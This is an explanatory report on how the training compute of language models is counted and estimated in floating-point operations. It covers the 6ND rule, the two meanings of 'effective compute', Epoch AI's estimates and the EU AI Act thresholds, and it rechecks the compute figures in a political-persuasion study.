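# Effective compute in floating-point operations as a measure of language model scale

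## What does it mean to give a language model's scale in floating-point operations?

In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "effective compute" is a measure of scale. It is roughly the amount of calculation that went into building a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used it in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) to study whether larger models are better at changing people's political opinions. Their models ranged from about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs to about 4.6 × 10^26. Forecasters of AI progress use the same term for a different quantity, and for models built a few years apart the two quantities can differ by a factor of ten.

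### FLOPs, parameters and tokens

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point). In this report, the plural, FLOPs, always means a total number of operations.

FLOPS can mean either the plural of FLOP, a count of operations, or FLOP per second, a measure of speed that engineers use to rate chips. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a post on the growth of training runs, gives its figures in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the total number of operations performed in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19. OpenAI compares it to the kilowatt-hour, a unit of energy built from a unit of power. The post counts an addition and a multiplication as two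 operations. Counting each pair as one would roughly halve the total reported for the same training run.

A machine that sustains 10^15 operations per second needs 10^9 seconds, or almost 32 years, to perform 10^24 FLOPs. A thousand such machines need less than 12 days if they divide the work perfectly. The total is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot infer the hardware, the duration or the cost from it.

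A language model is in effect one very long formula. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula, and N is how many there are. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word.

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in passages of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on example conversations, or reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. It also uses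 FLOPs (inference compute), but training totals don't include them.

### Why researchers count compute rather than parameters

Developers still name models by their number of parameters. The "8B" in Llama3-8B, for example, stands for eight billion. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale because it doesn't include how much text the model trained on. Four of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested show how much the amount of text can matter.

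| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Pre-training FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations, is roughly six times the product of a model's parameters and training tokens (the 6ND rule), so it reflects differences in either. Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, but their training compute is within 7% because Llama3-8B trained on nearly four times as many tokens. Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B have almost the same number of parameters, but their training compute differs almost fivefold.

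In its 2018 post, OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, and observed that only compute is easy to quantify. It argued for measuring the compute spent on a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because that is most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted operations instead of parameters because their research was usually limited by the number of operations, not by memory or communication between chips.

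Compute is useful as a measure of scale largely because it also tracks the finished model's loss, which is its error when it predicts text outside its training set. The main early evidence for this comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained many Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and measured the loss of each. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because language is not fully predictable.

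The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C_c is a constant from the fit. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11% from any starting point on the curve. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Adding parameters without data, or data without parameters, gave diminishing returns. With the number of parameters fixed, the ratio of the model's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. These results are the best argument for reducing a model to one number, because a researcher loses little by recording only the total compute if it predicts the loss and the details of the design barely affect it.

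People who cite the result for this purpose tend to omit two of its conditions. The first is that the curve assumes a model of the best size for the compute budget, trained with enough data and small enough batches. Two models trained with equal FLOPs can have different losses if one developer divided the budget badly or had another goal. Developers often train a small model for longer than the curve recommends, for example, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues did estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The second condition is that they measured error at predicting text. They said that someone still had to check whether lower loss improves performance on tasks that people care about, and persuading a stranger about politics is a very different task from predicting the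 next token of a web page.

### Two meanings of "effective compute"

In the glossary of the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues define effective compute as "The total FLOPs used to pre-train a model." This measure counts operations without adjusting for how well the developer used them, so a FLOP from 2020 counts the same as one from 2025.

Forecasters use effective compute to account for improvements in algorithms and training data. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm or better training data lets a developer reach any level of capability with less compute, so the whole curve shifts to the left. The factor by which it shifts is the compute efficiency gain, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the training compute. In an earlier summary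 of its research, Epoch AI described the same quantity as the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without any innovation.

Two hypothetical models show how much the definitions can differ. Suppose a developer trains one model today and another two years later, each with 10^24 FLOPs, all used for pre-training. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, which is close to what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The compute needed then halves three times in two years, so the efficiency gain is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

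| | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations performed in training | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| "Effective compute" in the persuasion study's sense | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| "Effective compute" in the forecasters' sense | 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |

The figure of 8 × 10^24 is an estimate of how many FLOPs the developer would have needed to match the later model with the methods of two years before, not a count of operations anyone performed. It depends on how much the methods improved, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time would put the later model anywhere from about 3 to about 28 times ahead.

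Unlike a plain count of operations, effective compute also depends on a reference date. The table treats the earlier model's methods as the standard. If the later methods were the standard, the later model's effective compute would be 10^24 and the earlier model's would be 1.25 × 10^23. The ratio would still be 8, but readers can't interpret either figure on its own unless the author says which year's methods are the standard.

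The choice of definition affects any plot of an outcome against scale. Under the persuasion study's definition, the two imaginary models sit at the same point on the horizontal axis, and any difference in their performance appears as scatter around the line. Under the forecasters' definition, the later model sits 0.9 units further right, where each unit is a factor of ten, because its better methods count as part of its scale. The persuasion study tested two real models that share a point, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both entered at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. They differ in post-training, which a count of pre-training operations excludes.

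### Where the two meanings come from

Hackenburg and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues for their measure in both the main text and the methods, but Kaplan and colleagues never use the phrase "effective compute". They use the word "effectively" twice, in remarks about other things, and they attach the subscript "eff" to the model size that reaches a given loss most efficiently.

They have two terms for compute. "Non-embedding training compute" is an estimate of the operations performed, excluding the part of the model that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The other, which they write C_min, is the least compute that would have reached the same loss if training had used very small batches. C_min is a corrected figure that could fairly be called "effective compute", but the persuasion study doesn't use it. All but one of the study's entries for open models match six times the number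 of parameters times the number of tokens. For the smallest model, 6 × 0.5 billion × 2.4 trillion gives 7.2 × 10^21, exactly the value in the table. The exception is Qwen1.5-110B-chat, listed with 110 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Its product is 2.64 × 10^24, but the table gives 1.98 × 10^24, which is what 3 trillion tokens would yield. The study's "effective compute" therefore includes no correction. The term is more confusing because the entries for proprietary models rest on estimates from Epoch AI, whose own writers use it in the other sense.

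The forecasters' meaning goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI and published four months after Kaplan and colleagues. (Tom Brown co-wrote both papers, which may be why the phrase and the citation appear together, though that is a guess.) They asked how many FLOPs it takes to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. The number had fallen by a factor of 25 by 2018 and 44 by 2019. OpenAI had already calculated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain over the same period and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective training compute".

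They interpreted the product by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they reached the capabilities of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is the saving in FLOPs relative to that brute-force scaling. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe the answer. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, partly because a gain measured on one image task may not carry over to other kinds of AI.

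Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, gave a formula for the "effective compute budget" of image models. The logarithm of this budget is the sum of a constant, a term that grows with every year after 2012, and a term for the logarithm of the FLOPs performed. Two models with identical FLOPs therefore have different budgets if they come from different years. Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2024.

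To avoid confusing the two meanings of "effective compute," the rest of this report uses a separate name for each quantity. *Pre-training compute* is the total FLOPs used in pre-training, which the persuasion study calls effective compute. *Training compute* is the total FLOPs used in pre-training and post-training. *Efficiency-adjusted compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated reference date. This is what forecasters call effective compute.

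## How is training compute calculated from parameters and tokens?

Written as a formula, with C for training compute, the 6ND rule is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six is the number of floating-point operations per parameter per token. Two occur in the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, and four in the backward pass, when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters.

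### Why six operations

Nearly all of a Transformer's parameters are weights in large matrices, and each weight links one input number to one output number. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its input for the current token is 3. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies the two to get 1.5 and adds the result to a running sum for that output. One multiplication and one addition make two FLOPs. (Strictly, a sum of 4,096 products needs only 4,095 additions, but the difference is too small to matter.)

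The backward pass starts from the prediction error and moves through the layers from last to first. When it reaches a layer, the computer already has an error signal for each of the layer's outputs, a number that measures how much the loss would change if that output rose slightly. Suppose the signal for this output is 0.2. The computer now has two things to calculate.

- To find how the loss depends on the weight, it multiplies the input by the signal (3 × 0.2 = 0.6) and adds the result to a total for the whole batch of text.
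- To give the previous layer an error signal of its own, it multiplies the weight by the signal (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) and adds the result to the signal for that input.

For each token, training takes two FLOPs per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the activations and the weights at two FLOPs each. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOPs.

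The algorithm also updates the weights, but only once per batch. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 65,536 tokens. Even if each update took 20 operations per weight, it would add only 0.0003 to the six operations per weight per token, so researchers normally ignore it.

A larger omission is the recomputation that some developers use to save memory. They discard most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the entire forward pass, their chips perform eight operations per parameter per token. The 6ND rule still gives six because it counts only the arithmetic that training requires.

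N follows from the shape of the model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, give the usual formula for a Transformer with l layers and a width of d, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token:

N = 12 × l × d²

Each layer has four matrices of d² parameters each for attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the other tokens in the passage. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, has another 8d², for a total of 12d² per layer. The largest model that Ferbach and colleagues trained has 30 layers and a width d of 2,560, so N is about 2.36 billion. They trained it on 52.3 billion tokens, so 6ND is 7.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, about a tenth of the smallest total in the persuasion study.

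### The persuasion study's figures, recalculated

Hackenburg and colleagues list parameters, tokens and compute side by side, so their figures for open models are easy to check. The 6ND column in the table below is calculated from their parameter and token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND | Compute listed in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^21 |
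| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 5.76 × 10^22 | 5.76 × 10^22 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.36 × 10^23 | 3.36 × 10^23 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | 110 billion | 4 trillion | 2.64 × 10^24 | 1.98 × 10^24 |
| Llama3-405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.645 × 10^25 | 3.645 × 10^25 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.791 × 10^25 | 3.791 × 10^25 |

Thirteen of the study's 14 entries for open models match the rule to the last digit, so the authors almost certainly calculated them rather than copying totals from the developers. The parameter counts are the rounded sizes in the models' names, so the entries are less precise than their digits suggest.

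The compute listed for the exception, Qwen1.5-110B-chat, fits 3 trillion tokens, the number the study gives for both versions of Qwen1.5-72B. Perhaps someone also used that number for the 110B model and then entered a different one in the token column, but this is a guess, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which number is right. Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint has the same entry, so the mismatch predates the paper's revision for *Science*.

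The choice between the two candidate figures makes little difference to the study's conclusions. The figures differ by 0.12 units on the study's base-10 logarithmic scale, and the models span 4.8 units. The choice also doesn't affect the study's cleanest test of scale, which includes only models that the authors chat-tuned, because they used this model as its developer released it.

### Attention and the vocabulary

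The derivation assumes that every operation involves a parameter and that every parameter is used in a multiplication for every token, but neither assumption is quite true of a Transformer.

Attention breaks the first one. The model has weights that prepare each token for comparison, and 6ND covers those. But the comparisons themselves multiply numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another, with no weight involved. Their cost depends on the context length n, the number of tokens that the model handles at once. For a model of the Llama type, Shen and colleagues put the training cost per token at

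72 × l × d² × (1 + n/6d)

plus a very small term. The part outside the brackets is 6N, so attention adds n/6d to the total that the rule gives. Their 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, which makes the addition one third. Their 70-million-parameter model is only 512 wide, and at the same context length attention costs 2.7 times as much as everything that the rule counts.

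Comparing tokens adds proportionally less compute in wider models. At a width of 16,384, it adds only 8% with a context of 8,192 tokens, but with a context of 131,072 tokens it takes more compute than all the calculations that use the model's weights. The formula also assumes that each token is compared with the whole passage. In a model that predicts the next token, each token can only be compared with earlier ones, so software that skips the unused comparisons does about half this work.

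The second assumption fails for the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, so the table adds parameters but practically no FLOPs. An output layer of the same size uses the full six FLOPs per parameter, because it performs a full matrix multiplication to turn the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their count in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included both in their 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model.

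That choice was part of a well-known disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues over how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more text. Both groups described the best model size as growing with C^a, where C is the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that a was about 0.88, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the model should be about 58 times larger and train on less than twice as much text under the first value, while both should grow tenfold under the second.

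Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, identified the causes with more than 900 training runs. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two datasets and found which size had the lowest loss at each of several compute budgets. They first copied the approach of Kaplan and colleagues, including leaving the output layer out of the compute count, and then made one correction at a time.

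| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the 2020 approach | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up at the start of training | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Step size reduced over the course of training | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Training settings tuned for each model size, with a constant step size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the output layer closed nearly half of the gap on one dataset and more than a third on the other. This changed only the recorded values of N and C, not the models or their training. Omitting the layer had understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. It also understated the small models' parameter counts by the same proportion, which pulls the exponent towards 1.

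Ferbach and colleagues checked whether the convention also affects the relation between compute and loss. They took a single set of runs, with models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, and calculated the compute in three ways. To each version they fitted the curve

L = a + e × C^−f

Here a is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, e is a constant, and f determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases.

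| Operations counted | Fitted exponent f | Fall in the removable loss per tenfold compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in the layers only, as in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.065 | 14% |
| Layers and attention, as used by the Chinese company DeepSeek | 0.069 | 15% |
| Layers and vocabulary, as in Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.074 | 16% |

The losses are identical in all three rows. Counting the vocabulary raises the compute figure by about 5% for the largest model but multiplies it by 3.7 for the smallest. The same fall in loss then happens over a narrower range of compute, so the curve looks steeper. None of the three formulas is complete, because none counts both attention and the vocabulary.

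The fitted floor affects the exponent even more. When Ferbach and colleagues kept the third formula and changed only the highest value allowed for a, the exponent moved from 0.048 to 0.074. Readers comparing exponents from two papers should therefore check how the researchers counted compute and treated the floor, because a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may have nothing to do with the models.

This problem affects the persuasion study much less because its models are larger, the smallest having about half a billion parameters. In the model closest to that size that Ferbach and colleagues trained, with 510 million parameters in its layers, the output layer would add 15% to the rule's figure and attention 22%, which together come to 0.14 units on the logarithmic scale. If the largest models needed no correction, this would narrow the study's 4.8-unit range by about 3% and steepen a line fitted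 through it by roughly as much. The percentages for the Qwen and Llama models will differ because their vocabularies and context lengths differ, but the percentages would have to be far larger to change this conclusion.

### Repeated text and images

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. If a developer trains a model on a dataset of 1 trillion tokens four times, D is 4 trillion. Processing a repeated token takes as many operations as processing a new one, though it may improve the model less.

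In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained a model with 4.87 million parameters on molecules written as text, in four passes over 42.4 billion tokens. Its loss at predicting hidden symbols fell throughout training. Its usefulness for predicting the properties of molecules peaked before the end of the first pass, so more than three quarters of the compute brought no further gain. Repetition can't have caused the peak, because the model had not yet seen any data twice. The result suggests that accumulated compute can be a poor stand-in for usefulness, at least for very small models in a specialised field.

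The rule also assumes that the data is text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), by researchers from the University of Freiburg and other German institutions, compared ways of predicting the best model size for a budget 20 times larger than any they had searched. A method that depends on C ≈ 6ND worked for ordinary language models but failed for models that learn to match images with captions. A likely reason is that these models have separate parts for images and text and train on captioned images, so a single N and a single D don't describe the computation well. A method that fitted model size directly to measured compute did better.

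### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest errors with the 6ND rule come from using the wrong N. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of most layers consists of many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts. The weights in the other experts are not multiplied, so they add no FLOPs for that token. N must therefore be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token.

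DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open model, in December 2024. The company says the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Parameters used as N | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| All | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOPs |

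The first result is correct. It puts DeepSeek-V3 at about half the compute of Llama3-70B, even though DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters. The second is 18 times too high and would place the model above Llama3-405B. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the error is 1.26 units, far more than attention or the vocabulary would account for in a model of this size.

The open models in the persuasion study are all dense, which means they use all their layers' weights for every token, so the question of whether to count total or active parameters doesn't arise. It would arise for anyone adding newer open models to the same graph, because many of those are mixtures of experts and their names often give the total number of parameters.

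## How is compute recorded, and estimated when developers do not publish it?

Anyone can apply the 6ND rule to the Llama and Qwen models, because their parameter and token counts are public. OpenAI and xAI don't publish these numbers for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so Hackenburg and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for these models in their persuasion study. The four include the largest models they tested. Such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and some could be wrong by much more.

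### Where compute figures come from

Some developers publish the total compute used to train a model. Inflection AI, for example, reported 10^25 FLOPs when it announced Inflection-2. More often, a technical report gives the number of parameters and training tokens, or the number of chips and the training time, and readers have to calculate the total from these. Epoch AI collects such details in a public database of more than 3,700 models.

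Epoch AI's staff enter a published total where there is one, according to *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the model's design and data, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used. If they have too little information for either method, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

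Epoch AI also grades the certainty of its entries. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for 90% of "Confident" entries. The factor is 10 for "Likely" entries and 31 for "Speculative" ones. Each grade is based on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model's compute may be more certain than its grade suggests.

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry because the only evidence about its hardware and training time is second-hand. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs. Taken literally, the Speculative grade means the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23, slightly less than Llama3-8B, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than the estimate for Grok-3. The evidence probably supports a narrower range, and Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOPs labels the same estimate "low-precision" rather than "speculative".

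### How the European Union counts compute

The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to calculate total compute. The European Commission interprets the rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The main threshold is 10^25 FLOPs. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

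A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

The guidelines define the total broadly. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

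| Activity | Counted towards 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that isn't publicly accessible | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
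| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with artificial data | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the EU's rules, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The persuasion study's figures cover only pre-training, so a model's total can be higher under the EU's rules than in the study.

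The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Qwen1.5-7B, at 1.68 × 10^23 FLOPs, would be above the 10^23 threshold, and Qwen1.5-4B, at 5.76 × 10^22, would be below it.

Developers can calculate total compute from their hardware or from the model's design, and the Commission gives the 6ND rule as an example of the second method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, which is at most 0.15 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. This requirement is far more precise than Epoch AI's best grade. But developers submit the figures through a confidential platform, so they don't automatically reach researchers.

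The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs may change. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission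 had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

### Estimating compute from hardware

Outsiders sometimes know more about a developer's chips than about its model. They can then estimate the total with a different formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Chips in a large training run operate well below this speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed they achieve, and Epoch AI puts the typical range at 30–50%.

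GPT-4.5 is a useful example because its compute is disputed. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI estimated how many Nvidia H100 chips OpenAI used and how long the training run lasted. The table combines the two low estimates (10th percentiles) and the two high estimates (90th percentiles). Both calculations use the Commission's peak speed for the H100, 989 trillion operations per second, and an assumed utilisation of 40%.

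| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Training time | 90 days (7.8 million seconds) | 165 days (14.3 million seconds) |
| Peak speed per chip | 9.89 × 10^14 per second | 9.89 × 10^14 per second |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOPs |

If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the range widens to between 0.9 × 10^26 and 7.1 × 10^26. The calculation assumes that all the chips worked on this one model throughout.

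Peak speed is also uncertain when the number format is unknown, because a chip works faster with less precise formats. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained on a single chip for a week in an unreported format. The choice of format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's compute from its scores on standard tests, such as the multiple-choice exams MMLU and GPQA. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score and takes the median across the tests.

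Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 13% too high, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high.

The method overestimates the compute used by developers with better algorithms, because they get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and its score would probably have led to an overestimate.

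An estimate from benchmark scores is therefore closer to efficiency-adjusted compute, measured relative to the comparison models' methods, than to a count of operations. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

The method also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use extra inference compute to improve their answers. Epoch AI includes them in its list of models above 10^25 FLOPs because of their performance and OpenAI's resources, but doesn't give a compute figure for them.

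The list has no figure for any frontier model released in 2026. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, and the latest with compute figures are Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 5.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI marks both figures as speculative. A researcher who wanted to add a 2026 frontier model to the persuasion study's graph would need to find an estimate elsewhere or make one.

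### The closed models in the persuasion study

For two of the four closed models, the persuasion study's figures match those in Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Persuasion study | Epoch AI's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.578 × 10^24 | No entry (below the list's minimum) |
| GPT-4o | 3.81 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | 4.64 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |

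The compute estimate for Grok-3 has the best evidence. Epoch AI based it on xAI's hardware, the training time and public statements by the company and Elon Musk, and labelled it "high-precision".

The GPT-4o figure comes from benchmark scores. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, so the true value could easily be a third of the study's figure. The GPT-4o estimate matters more than the others because Hackenburg and colleagues tested that model in all three of their experiments.

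Hackenburg and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's compute by multiplying Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 by ten, although the caption of their main graph suggests that they used an Epoch AI estimate for GPT-4.5 directly. They attributed the factor of ten to "industry insiders", with links to a social media post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and an article in the newsletter *Interconnects*. The result has all the uncertainty of the GPT-4 estimate, plus the uncertainty in the factor of ten.

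This estimate for GPT-4.5 is still probably better than the one in Epoch AI's list, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.3 times lower and appears to come from benchmark scores. The hardware calculation gives at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest training time, utilisation would have to be about 21%, well below the usual range, to produce the listed figure. Epoch AI wrote that it had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOPs. GPT-4.5 had 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o by the higher estimate, but only 1.7 times by the lower one.

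The study lists GPT-3.5 with about 20 billion parameters and 2.578 × 10^24 FLOPs, attributing both to Epoch AI, but the two numbers are hard to reconcile. Under the 6ND rule, a dense model of that size would have needed about 21 trillion training tokens, 40% more than Llama3-405B used, though Llama3-405B is newer and much larger. With 4 trillion tokens, as for several of the Qwen models, a 20-billion-parameter model would need only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than a fifth of the listed compute. The two numbers probably describe different models or come from incompatible guesses. The study's analysis of scale uses only the compute figure, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt that figure.

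### What an error does to the results

An error in a model's recorded compute moves the model left or right on the graph without changing how persuasive it was. How much the error matters depends on how steeply persuasion rises with compute. The study's pooled slope is 1.59 percentage points (pp) per order of magnitude. If a model's recorded compute is three times the true value, the model sits 0.48 orders of magnitude too far right, where the line is 0.76 pp higher.

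| Error in compute | Example | Shift in orders of magnitude | Equivalent at the pooled slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 2.2 | Average error of benchmark estimates | 0.34 | 0.54 pp |
| Factor of 3 | Limit of the "Confident" range | 0.48 | 0.76 pp |
| Factor of 3.3 | Gap between the two GPT-4.5 figures | 0.52 | 0.82 pp |
| Factor of 10 | Limit of the "Likely" range | 1.00 | 1.59 pp |
| Factor of 31 | Limit of the "Speculative" range | 1.49 | 2.37 pp |

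Random errors in compute estimates flatten the line a researcher fits through many models. Suppose that persuasiveness rises steadily with true compute, but that the estimates overstate some models' compute and understate others' at random. The models that appear largest will tend to be ones with overstated compute, so they will be less persuasive than expected for their apparent size. The models that appear smallest will tend to be more persuasive than expected, because their compute tends to be understated, so the fitted line rises less steeply than it should.

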